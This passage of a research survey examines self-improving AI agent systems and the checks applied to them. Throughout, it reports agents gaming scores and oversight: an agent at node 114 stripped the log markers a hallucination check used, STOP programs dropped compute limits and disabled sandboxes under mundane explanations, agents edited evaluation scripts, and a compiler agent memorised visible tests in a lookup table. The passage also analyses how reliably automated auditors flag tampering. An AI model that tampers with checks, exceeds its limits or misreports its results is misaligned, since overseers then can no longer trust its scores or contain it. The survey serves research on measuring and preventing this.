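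In one round, for example, one version reported whether a command had failed, another could read very long outputs, and the combined agent did both.

The researchers measured the result only after the search had finished. They froze the final agent and ran it on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems, and 50 each from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. They also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine from the same starting agent. These are the averages of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

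| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Pro results are more favorable to ELITE than they look. The other two systems used the same 60 tasks to guide their searches, so their scores probably include some luck and some adaptation to those tasks. ELITE's search had no access to its agents' results on them. Its gains also carried over to the other benchmarks, where the other systems barely improved.

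The lead over the starting agent on those benchmarks is only about four or five tasks out of 50 on Verified and about three on Polyglot. But the pattern was similar with another base model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, though the researchers ran each competing system only once with it. ELITE was also cheaper with DeepSeek, at about $8 per search compared with $30 to $45.

The researchers tested the role of the score more directly by building seven versions each round and keeping the one that solved the most of 30 Pro tasks. The system built this way reached 91.7% on Pro, higher than ELITE, but only 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. This pattern is consistent with score-based selection favoring edits that suit the test, although it comes from a single run.

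ELITE removes the reward for version B's trick, because a candidate gains nothing by reporting 1.0. But it still depends on fixed checks. When the researchers removed the scripts in steps 3 and 5, the final agents scored 59.4%, 51.3% and 45.3% on the three benchmarks, all below the starting agent's scores. The scripts are also crude. In one run, they rejected seven of 48 versions, six of them because of a faulty type check.

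A system without a score also cannot detect when it gets worse. In the same run, two of the five accepted updates lowered the agent's performance on Pro, which the researchers discovered only by testing the saved versions afterward. Most of the overall rise from 60.0% to 86.7% came from the first update, which reached 81.7%. ELITE therefore shows that a capable model can improve a simple agent by reading its code, but it gives less reason to expect this to keep working once the obvious faults are gone.

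### Who changes the score, and when

People can revise a score between runs and still keep it fixed during each run. Before using their scoring program, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran it on solutions they knew to be correct, and it marked them as failures on 23 of 50 tasks. They traced the failures to five causes, fixed the two that affected several tasks and assembled a new set of 55 tasks. If they had kept the first version, they would have blamed the model for the scorer's mistakes.

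A fixed outer loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine's allows this kind of correction. But scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so people need to rerun the old and new agents on the revised test. If an agent scored 0.66 on the old test and its successor scores 0.58 on a harder one, the successor may still be better.

People can also decide in advance how a score will change during a run. Iacob and colleagues did this with the robotics task from Hyperagents, in which agents write reward functions for a robot. The robot first had to walk, and the tests added wider obstacles after 20 and 50 evaluations. The agents could not change this schedule. On a separate jumping test, the average score was 0.365 with the schedule and 0.306 with fixed tests. All five runs with the schedule produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five with fixed tests.

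*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* goes further by letting the system develop new evaluators and put them into use during a run. To keep this under control, it divides the search into periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and scores every agent that needs it.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
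3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it beats the current evaluator on those examples.
4. The system deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator and scores agents again as needed.

The fixed examples, which Iacob and colleagues call an anchor, enforce the rule used to select version A over version B. A reviewer that accepted every paper would give the agent that writes them a 100% acceptance rate, but it would score only 50% on an anchor with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers.

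Deleting the old scores matters because scores from lenient and strict reviewers aren't comparable. When the researchers kept the old scores, the scores accumulated and the system stopped replacing its reviewers.

How well the anchor protects against adopting a worse evaluator depends on how precisely accuracy on the anchor is measured. Iacob and colleagues prove that if each evaluator's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy on the anchor, a new evaluator can be at most 2η worse than the one it replaces. With measurement errors of up to three percentage points, a replacement could be up to six points worse.

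The anchor also cannot teach an evaluator to judge kinds of work that the anchor does not contain. Iacob and colleagues tried to address this limit by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated AI-written and human-written papers more evenly, but its accuracy on held-out human decisions was 80%, compared with 84% for an earlier reviewer. No human reviewer read the AI-written papers, so nobody knows how many of them deserved rejection.

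## What systems did when they could edit the score or its limits

Most recorded cases are less blatant than a hypothetical candidate that makes the scoring code report 1.0 every time. Models rewriting a scaffold have dropped limits on computation, proposed running code outside its sandbox, and removed log markers that a check depended on. When they explained the change, they gave an ordinary engineering reason.

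### How STOP lost its limits

STOP limits how often an improver can call the utility function and the language model. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce these limits, most generated programs kept to them at first. But the programs that ignored them performed better, so the improver selected those. This can happen without any intent to break a limit. Suppose one proposal in twenty ignores the limit, perhaps through carelessness, and always wins. With six proposals per round, the chance that such a proposal wins is 26% in the first round and 79% within five rounds. Every later version then descends from it.

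The model also often dropped the limits written in the seed improver's prompt, for "simplification". These deletions are easy to mistake for ordinary tidying, because a sentence that only restricts a program looks dispensable and removing it causes no error.

Enforcing the limits in code worked better. The researchers built the limits into the language model object they gave the improver, but at least one proposed program still tried to create a new object with larger limits. Zelikman and colleagues give no counts, so we don't know how often any of this happened.

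### The sandbox experiment

The researchers counted attempts to switch off a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do to the computer it runs on. They added a setting, `use_sandbox=True`, to the code that runs and scores candidates, and asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to each generate 10,000 independent improvements to the seed improver. They also tried a version with a comment beside the setting instructing the model not to change it.

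| Share of programs that switched off the sandbox | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the comment | 0.42% (0.31–0.57%) | 0.12% (0.07–0.21%) |
| With the comment | 0.46% (0.35–0.61%) | 0.17% (0.11–0.27%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. GPT-4 produced 42 such programs without the warning and 46 with it, and GPT-3.5 produced 12 without it and 17 with it. Neither increase was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the warning backfired. There is also no evidence that it helped, although the GPT-4 data are compatible with a reduction of up to about a third.

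GPT-4 switched off the sandbox about three times as often as GPT-3.5, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This may be because GPT-4 made more ambitious changes in general.

These percentages come from a crude text search, so they measure how often suspicious text appeared rather than how often a program escaped. The researchers did not run any of the programs. They searched each one for the setting changed to `False` and for `exec(`, Python's command for running text as code. The search counts a program even if the match is in a comment or in a section that never runs, and it misses the setting change if the spacing is different. Zelikman and colleagues accept that some of the code they counted might never run, but they consider it bad safety practice to include it at all.

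A low rate per proposal can still add up over a run. At 0.42%, a round of six proposals has a 2.5% chance of including at least one that switches off the sandbox, and a round of 36 has a 14% chance. Whether the improver then selects that proposal depends on the proposal's score.

The explanations in the programs were mundane. One described the change as a "more efficient scoring mechanism". Another was a proposal to save computation by scoring every candidate outside the sandbox and then retesting the best few inside it, but any harmful code would already have run before the retest.

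Zelikman and colleagues read the model's plans and found no mention of anything malicious. They draw no conclusion about intent, which they call "ill-defined" for a model. That seems right, because the model also generated the explanation, which may not reflect what produced the edit. A reviewer searching for suspicious comments would have found nothing.

Rates of cheating can be far higher when the model can edit the scoring script. Atinafu and Cohen tested this with agents that were told to improve a machine-learning metric and were not encouraged to cheat. They used two agent designs, each with two language models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen. The agents tried to change the evaluation script or its reported result in half of the episodes, but never tried to read the test data during training.

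When the evaluation script was editable, half of the episodes ended with a compromised score, compared with none when the researchers scored the work with an untouched external copy. The second result follows from the setup, since the external score replaced whatever the agent's version produced.

The 50% figure may depend mostly on how the researchers built the agents. It was the same for both language models, and the two agent designs had equal numbers of episodes, so one design may have edited the script every time and the other never. Each episode also started with fresh files, so the experiment does not show what happens when a system keeps such edits and builds on them.

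### The agent that removed the markers

In one case, the Darwin Gödel Machine did keep such an edit. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that when its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up tool calls, writing a command and a plausible result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed and described what each had verified, but none of them had run.

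A false test log can mislead the agent as well as its users. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the false log became part of the model's later input, and the agent then continued as if its code had passed the tests. Sakana AI calls this reward hacking too, but a false log does not directly change a benchmark score, because the benchmark runs its own tests.

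Zhang and colleagues then ran the system for 150 iterations to see whether it could fix the problem. They tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that an agent that invents tool calls on one task will probably do so on others. For each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log free of invented calls. It could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model, but only if the log had no invented calls. The final score was the average over the three tasks, from 0 to 2.

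The check for invented calls worked as follows:

1. When the agent really used a tool, its code added special markers to the log.
2. When the model invented a call, it tended to imitate a real log entry, including the markers.
3. A checking function searched the model's ordinary text for those markers. If it found any, it counted the call as invented.

The researchers hid the checking function from the agents while the agents edited themselves. But the code that added the markers in step 1 was in each agent's main file, which the agent could edit. The researchers protected that code only with an instruction not to change the markers.

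The agent at node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It did this by removing the markers that the check used to detect invented tool calls, without solving the underlying problem. Its new code still recorded each tool's name, input and result, but in a different format, described in a comment as a "structured format".

Node 96 had the second-highest score, an average of 1.67 over three tasks, or five of the six available points. It partly fixed the problem of invented tool calls. Its ancestors had first improved the logging to make these calls easier to detect. Later versions tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output when the code found that no tool had run.

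A search that returned the agent with the highest score would have chosen node 114 over node 96. The score measured only what could be detected from the markers, so it didn't show the problem, and the researchers had to look at the code. Sakana AI reports that they caught it because the system keeps a traceable record of every change.

Node 114 did not change the scoring code, which was external and hidden, but agents could edit the records that code depended on. A designer who checked only whether agents could reach the scoring function would have judged this setup safe.

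Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see the checking functions, but they give no figures for the size of the effect. Hiding the functions evidently did not prevent the cheating, perhaps because the logging code and the instruction about the markers were enough for agents to infer that the markers mattered. Node 114 may instead have changed the format for ordinary reasons and received its perfect score by accident.

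The paper describes one such agent in detail. Sakana AI says that markers disappeared "in some cases" and that the system proposed real solutions in many others. The experiment is strong evidence that an editable record can defeat a protected check, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens, because neither source gives a rate.

### What counts as harness tampering

Counting such edits in published runs requires a definition that a reviewer can apply to code. Wang and colleagues developed one and used it to audit several self-improving systems. They call the broader problem harness tampering. They treat all the edits in one iteration as a single change, and they record a finding only if the change breaks one of seven obligations and the auditor can trace the violation to it.

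The examples in this table are invented to show how broad the obligations are.

| Obligation | What it requires | An edit that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | "Accuracy" counts answers in the right format, correct or not |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | A test that timed out appears in the log as passed |
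| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows the procedure that governs it | A vote among five answers always returns the first |
| Authorization and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | The agent opens a file outside its folder |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files and data stay intact | A cleanup step deletes a file it should preserve |
| Provenance | A result has the correct source and version | A new agent's result appears under its parent's name |
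| Completeness | Nothing required is missing | An average leaves out tasks that crashed |

All seven of these edits would count under this definition, which doesn't depend on intent or benefit. Some would raise a score, and others would lower it or have no effect. For example, a voting function that ignores four of its five answers will probably perform worse.

Wang and colleagues also describe harness tampering informally as a change that raises measured performance without a matching gain in ability. The test they apply is much broader, so readers who have the informal description in mind will probably think the results are more alarming than they are.

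Each finding also has a functional role, such as evaluation or recording, based on what the edited code does, not where it is in the system. An agent's routine for checking its own answers can therefore count as evaluation even if it has no connection to the official score. In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings concern evaluation, but these may include edits to the agents' own evaluation code, which is separate from the official evaluator.

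### The reported rates

Wang and colleagues used the language model GPT 5.6 Luna to audit the published records of four self-improving systems. One of them, AFlow, searches for better ways to arrange a series of model calls.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 |
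| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 |

The audit covers only the main self-improvement runs from each paper. It therefore probably excludes node 114, which came from a side experiment.

The type of finding varied by system. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the largest group (30%) concerned recording, including changes to logs. In AFlow, 48% were failures of provenance. These breakdowns are rough guides at best, because Luna often misclassified what it found. In a test on edits with known labels, it located 74.9% of the tampered ones but assigned the correct role to only 40.2% and the correct obligation to 46.0%. The last two percentages count missed edits as wrong, so Luna got the role right for a little over half of the edits it found.

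The rates don't show that any system's reported improvement was false. Testing that would require repairing the code behind each finding, running the agent again and comparing the official scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on the full Polyglot benchmark suggest that much of its improvement was real.

### How often is a flag correct?

Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of possible auditors by planting edits in real changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow. Another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, wrote the edits in pairs. One edit in each pair broke an obligation, and the other was harmless but had the same location and apparent purpose. The auditors had to find the lines that contained tampering.

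Luna found 74.9% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. That sounds accurate, but the chance that a particular flag is correct also depends on how common tampering is. If p is the share of edits that are tampered with, then

share of flags that are correct = 0.749p / (0.749p + 0.063(1 − p))

Suppose an auditor with these error rates examines 1,000 edits:

| | If 10% are tampered with | If 2% are tampered with |
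|---|---|---|
| Tampered edits | 100 | 20 |
| Tampered edits flagged | 75 | 15 |
| Harmless edits flagged | 57 | 62 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 57% | 20% |

In the second case, four out of five flags are wrong, even though the auditor is as accurate as in the first. Wang and colleagues do not know the true share in real runs, which the audit is meant to help estimate.

The published rates are also hard to interpret because they count iterations, and one iteration can contain many edits. If an iteration contained 15 harmless edits and each had an independent 6.3% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag would be 62%, close to the 63.1% reported for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its findings may be real, but the rate alone cannot rule out that they are all false.

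The rate of false flags in ordinary code could be lower or higher than the measured rate. The harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering, so most ordinary edits should be easier to clear. But the researchers measured false positives only on those planted edits, and real code may contain confusing cases unlike them. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, but the main paper gives no error rate for real edits.

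Choosing a different auditor would change the balance between missed tampering and false flags. The first two columns come from the planted-edit test, and the last two apply the same formula.

| Auditor | Tampered edits found | Harmless edits flagged | Correct flags if 10% are tampered with | Correct flags if 2% are tampered with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | 57% | 20% |
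| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | 51% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | 50% | 15% |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.8% | 3.2% | 67% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | 93% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | 10% | 2% |

Sol found more of the planted tampering than Luna did, but a slightly smaller share of its flags would be correct. The test cost $244 with Sol and about $8 with Luna, so Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real audit. The trained version of Qwen found most of the tampering by flagging almost everything.

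Gemini 3.7 Flash missed three quarters of the tampered edits but hardly ever flagged a harmless one. It would therefore be a poor safety check but a useful second opinion on how common tampering is. If it also flagged a large share of the real changes, the high rates would be much more convincing. However, its false-positive rate is based on very few errors, so the percentages in the last two columns are less certain than they look.

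### Why does ADAS have the highest rate?

ADAS has the highest rate even though each of its candidates is a single function. Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit much more of their own code, so ADAS would be unlikely to rank first if the audit mainly measured interference with scores.

One possible explanation is that Luna is less reliable on ADAS code. None of the planted edits came from ADAS, so nobody measured Luna's accuracy there. If each function contained one edit to judge, an auditor that finds 74.9% of tampering should flag at most about 75% of the functions, even if all of them were tampered with. Luna flagged 84.6%. Either many functions contained several separate faults, or Luna flagged ADAS code more readily than it flagged the planted edits.

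ADAS's meta agent writes a complete function every round, which may also raise the count because the same mistake can appear as a new finding each time. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a child inherits most of its parent's code, and inherited faults do not count again.

Many of the findings may be ordinary bugs. The largest group by role, 42%, concerns execution, and the largest by obligation, 41%, concerns procedural integrity. The ADAS prompts suggest that faulty code was a familiar problem. Hu and colleagues listed mistakes the meta agent might make and included a review step to check whether the code is "actually doing what it is supposed to do". A function described as taking a careful vote among several answers would break an obligation if it returned the first one, but it wouldn't interfere with the score.

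For these reasons, the 84.6% figure is better evidence of faulty code than of cheating. Some cases may still be serious, and someone would have to read the individual findings to separate those from the bugs. A more useful audit would report separately how many edits could change the official score, how many did change it, and how many only made the agent work differently from its description.

### Do the problems accumulate?

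Some findings remained in the code for a long time. Wang and colleagues identified the best agent at each iteration, traced its ancestors and counted the findings still present in its code. By the end of the runs, the best agents contained an average of 5.2 findings in Hyperagents, 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.3 in AFlow. They could not do this for ADAS because its published records do not show which agents descended from which.

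In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after runs of 80 to 100 iterations. Selection by task score favors keeping an edit that raises the score and creates no particular pressure to remove one that leaves it unchanged.

A harmless edit that Luna wrongly flagged early in a run also remains a finding in every descendant that inherits it. If 57% of the flags are correct, about three of the 5.2 findings in the best Hyperagents agents are real. If only 20% are correct, about one is. These estimates leave out any tampering that Luna missed. The two systems also ran longer than AFlow, which gave findings more time to build up.

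Cheating can become less common as agents are repeatedly rewritten. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents called AIDE and measured how often they hacked their reward when writing kernels, the small programs that perform heavy calculations on a processor. The 38 test cases were of a type not used to select the agents. The rate fell from 55% for the earliest agent to 39% for a later one and 32% for the last. A human-designed agent had a rate of 39%.

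The fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine test cases in a single line of agents, so it is only moderate evidence of a trend. The paper does not identify which rewrites caused it. The percentages also concern cheating on individual tasks, whereas node 114 changed the records used to judge the agent itself. But the developers had deliberately separated the signals that guided agents during a task from those that decided which rewrites to keep. Cheating fell while rewrites were being selected for better work, using a grade that did not measure reward hacking.

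## How a score that cannot be edited is still exploited

The agent at node 114 got its perfect score by changing its own logs, and moving those logs out of its reach would have stopped it. But a candidate can also get a misleading score without altering any part of the scoring system. The scoring code may contain a mistake, the tests may be easier to satisfy than the real goal, or the winning candidate may have been lucky.

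### A mistake in the scoring code

STOP's main task asked programs to predict a list of labels, each 0 or 1. An early version of the scoring code calculated accuracy with one line of NumPy, a Python library for working with arrays of numbers:

```
acc = np.sum(y_hat == y) / n_test
```

Here `y_hat` holds the predictions, `y` holds the correct labels and `n_test` is the number of labels. If both arrays are flat and have the same length, `==` compares them position by position and the line works correctly. Zelikman and colleagues had not considered that a program might return its predictions in an array with different dimensions. When one did, NumPy raised no error, and the scoring code returned an "accuracy" of over 1000%.

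A small example shows how. Suppose the correct labels are 1, 0, 1, 0, and a program predicts all four correctly but returns them as a column instead of a flat list. NumPy then compares every prediction with every label:

| Prediction | Label 1 | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 0 | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | match | | match | | 2 |
| 0 | | match | | match | 2 |
| 1 | match | | match | | 2 |
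| 0 | | match | | match | 2 |

There are eight matches but only four labels, so the accuracy comes out as 200%.

Zelikman and colleagues do not give the shape of the array, but a column would explain an accuracy of about 1000%. The published scoring code uses 20 labels, so comparing each of 20 predictions with every label would give 400 comparisons. If ten of the labels are 1, each prediction matches ten labels whether it is right or wrong. That makes 200 matches, which divided by 20 gives an accuracy of 1000%.

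When a program returns its predictions as a column, the score also stops favoring correct predictions. If 12 of the 20 labels are 1, perfect predictions produce 12 × 12 + 8 × 8 = 208 matches, or 1040%. A program that always predicts 1 would win with 20 × 12 = 240 matches, or 1200%.

A program can exploit this mistake without access to the scoring code. Making that code impossible to edit would have preserved the mistake, and any program that returned a column would have beaten every program that returned a flat list. The researchers' later version flattens both arrays before comparing them.

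This mistake was easy to notice because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Capping the score at 100% would have hidden the problem by turning an impossible score into a perfect one. The printed scoring code for one of the transfer tasks, parity without noise, still compares the arrays without flattening them. The reported averages for that task give no sign that any program triggered the error.

A mistake in a scoring script can also make scores too low. In AIDE², the system described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the held-out scoring script for one task crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch appears to be a genuine repair, but it means the agent's code could affect its own held-out grade. It also makes grades on that task hard to compare between agents with and without the patch.

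### Passing the visible tests without reaching the goal

Correct scoring code still measures only what its tests cover. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly edit a program to improve its score. The agents saw one score during the search, and the researchers then checked the results with a more realistic test the agents had never seen.

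| | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 43 kernels for graphics processors | 10 problems such as scheduling and packing |
| Visible score | Speed of the kernel by itself | Results on a limited set of cases |
| Held-out score | Speed of training a whole model that uses the kernel | Results on the full hidden set of cases |
| Optimizations that raised only the visible score | 73.8% | 46.8% |

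The study used three models from late 2025 and ran each search for 100 steps, three times per task. Longer searches made the problem worse on KernelBench, where the gap between the rates of visible and real success grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The 73.8% figure probably includes some honest work. Suppose a kernel accounts for 2% of training time and an agent makes it twice as fast. Training then takes only 1% less time, a difference that normal variation in timing could hide. Under the study's definition, this would be reward hacking if the measured training speed did not rise, even though the kernel was faster. Other cases are much worse, such as the edits Zhao and colleagues mention that switch off the gradient calculations a model needs to learn.

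The researchers also had the agents review their own work for signs of reward hacking. When agents did this after every improvement in the visible score, the rate of hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. The increase may be partly chance, since only ten ALE-Bench problems were used, but self-review was not a dependable fix.

SpecBench tests agents on building whole programs from a written specification. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests check them in combination. For a database, visible tests might check separately that it can join tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both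 sets of tests.

Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. In most settings, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so their visible scores barely differed. The coding agent Claude Code had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under three different search methods. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none reached zero. The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, which nine out of ten runs stay below, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only a modest part of the variation.

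The clearest exploit came from the task of building a compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run. One agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognized each test program and returned the saved output. The same search had already found a real compiler:

| Version | Visible tests | Held-out tests |
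|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% |

The search chose the lookup table because it compared only the visible scores. Hiding the expected outputs wouldn't have prevented this, since the agent generated them itself. An outer loop that selects scaffolds by a visible score can make the same choice.

Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out tests, largely because its features did not share information about tables and columns.

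An honest but imperfect program can also score lower on hidden tests than on visible ones, so the gap between the two scores does not measure cheating. Suppose each feature of such a program works 90% of the time and failures are independent. The program will pass 90% of visible tests that use one feature, but only about 73% of hidden tests that use three. This 17-point gap arises without any shortcut, but a user who saw only the visible score would still overestimate the program.

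Adding combined tests to the visible set cut the gap from 35 to 9 points for the database but widened it by 25 points for the compiler, and barely changed it on several other tasks. A larger test set can also miss a whole category of behavior. Claude's C Compiler, which an Anthropic model wrote under human supervision, passes a standard suite of over 900 programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the standard suite had never tested for.

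### Why did reward hacking fall in AIDE²?

AIDE² comes from the same company as SpecBench, Weco AI. It evaluates a rewritten agent as follows:

1. The agent works on a set of research tasks, with a fixed budget for each. It sees a public score for every solution it tries.
2. It chooses one solution to submit for each task.
3. The outer loop scores those solutions on private data and averages the results.
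4. The new agent replaces the current one only if this average is the highest so far.

In the main run, the loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Keeping the private grade separate from the public score affected which rewrites the loop kept. Across three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score.

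Over the same run, the rate of reward hacking on kernels fell from 55% to 39% and then to 32%. The final agent's seven-point advantage over the human-designed agent amounts to about three of the 38 test cases, so it could easily be due to chance.

Each case paired a kernel with a program that trains a model. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it seemed more than 2% faster by itself but crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup there. The SpecBench study counted a kernel only if it brought no gain in training. For example, a kernel that is 50% faster by itself and 10% faster in training would count as reward hacking in the AIDE² study but not in the SpecBench study. The 55% and 73.8% figures are therefore not comparable.

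The paper does not identify which rewrites caused the fall, because the researchers tested only three agents from this line: the original and those accepted at steps 47 and 85. Five accepted rewrites separate the first two agents, and two more separate the second from the third. Finding the cause would require testing the agents in between or removing individual changes from the final agent.

One plausible cause is a reminder in the final agent's prompts that private data will determine the score, so the model should prefer solutions likely to work on that data. Another change, a penalty for unusually high scores, is an unlikely cause because it never changed which solution the agent chose in the held-out runs that the researchers replayed.

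A lower rate could also mean, less encouragingly, that later agents produced fewer apparent speedups, since a kernel that shows no speedup cannot count as reward hacking. The rate can be interpreted only alongside the number of kernels that became faster in training.

The results fit the idea that selecting agents on private data discourages reward hacking, but the experiment did not test this directly. A direct test would run the same outer loop twice from the same starting agent, selecting by the public score in one run and by the private grade in the other.

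### When the best candidate was lucky

Private data does not remove luck. Suppose a search produces 30 candidates that would each answer 35% of questions correctly in the long run, and it scores each of them on 32 questions. ADAS used these numbers of rounds and validation questions on GPQA, and its agents scored about 35% on the test. The standard error of one score is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 32) = 0.084

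or about 8 percentage points. With 30 independent, normally distributed errors, the largest will on average be about 2.04 standard errors above zero. The best candidate will therefore appear about 17 points better than it is, with a score of about 52% instead of 35%.

The errors are not independent, because all the candidates answer the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, every reported score is too high, but the ranking stays the same. Only luck that differs between candidates can change which one wins. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the advantage from selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, it falls from about 17 points to 9.

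Candidates also differ in ability, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two. On a fresh set of questions, the winner's measured gain will on average exceed its true gain by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and h² is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from real differences in ability. The value of κ depends on the number of candidates and is about 2.04 for 30.

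If the candidates are equally good, h² is 0 and the formula gives the same 17 points as before. If real differences contribute as much variance as luck, h² is 0.5 and σ rises to about 12 points. The winner will then score about 24 points above average but really be about 12 points better, so the measured improvement is twice the true one.

Luck can also make a harmful rewrite look useful. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement has a standard error of 5 points, the rewrite will appear to improve accuracy about 16% of the time. In those cases, the apparent gain will average 2.6 points.

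The size of the effect varied widely in El and colleagues' experiments. In their ADAS-style searches on GPQA, the chosen agents scored 2.6 to 5.3 points lower on new questions than on the 32 used to select them. This is much less than 17, partly because the agents shared questions and differed in ability. The researchers also asked each question five times, which reduced the randomness in the model's answers. The drop on MMLU, described earlier for one version of the search, ranged from 8.5 to 10.8 points across all three versions, even with 128 selection questions. On DROP, there was almost no change. Because the results differ so much, nobody can correct a reported score by subtracting a standard amount for luck.

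### Why a held-out test cannot repair the choice

A held-out test would accurately estimate the lucky winner's ability. In the example, the estimate would be about 35% instead of 52%. But the test cannot recover a better candidate that the search has already discarded.

Suppose one candidate has a true accuracy of 40% and another has 35%. If each answers a separate set of 32 questions, the weaker one will score higher about a third of the time. With 320 questions each, it will score higher about a tenth of the time. A held-out test on only the higher scorer measures how good that candidate is but can't show whether the search should have chosen the other.

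A wrong choice also affects later rounds, because the system builds on the candidate it keeps. The AIDE² researchers warn that a single noisy comparison could derail the rest of a run.

*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) suggests searching with comparable tests that take little compute and saving more of the budget for the final choice. The proposed method includes successive halving, which tests many candidates briefly, drops the weaker ones and tests the rest more thoroughly. This improves the choice, but the tests used to make it are no longer held out, so the final score still has to come from another set of tasks.

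### How much of a reported gain is real?

An evolved scaffold can also score higher because the search gave it more attempts, not because it is better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared scaffold evolution with simpler ways of using the same budget. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line, and gave each method five attempts or rounds. These are the averages for three models:

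| Method | No access to test results | With test results: solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeatedly revising the solution | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolving one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Adapting the scaffold to each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The original scaffold solved 67.6% of the tasks in a single attempt. The evolved scaffold, which had access to test results, solved 69.7% in a single attempt and 79.0% with several. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the extra attempts.

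The researchers then evolved a scaffold on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 34. The original and evolved scaffolds both averaged 63.2%. One model gained 1.2 points, one did not change and one lost 1.4.

This result is a strong reason not to assume that gains carry over, but weaker evidence that scaffold evolution cannot work. With one attempt at each of 10 tasks, a score near 63% has a standard error of about 15 points, so the choice between versions may have been close to random. A test of 34 tasks could also miss a real gain of a few points. The experiment also tested only one evolution method, with its search for ready-made scaffolds turned off.

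Scaffold changes helped much more in long, unfamiliar games. On ARC-AGI-3, where agents have to discover the rules of a game by playing it, letting Claude Opus 4.8 adapt its scaffold raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. Agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive images from the game. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that these games leave more room for improvement and give more detailed feedback than Terminal-Bench. But each agent adapted its scaffold to the game it was scored on, so the results do not show that the scaffold would do better on new games.

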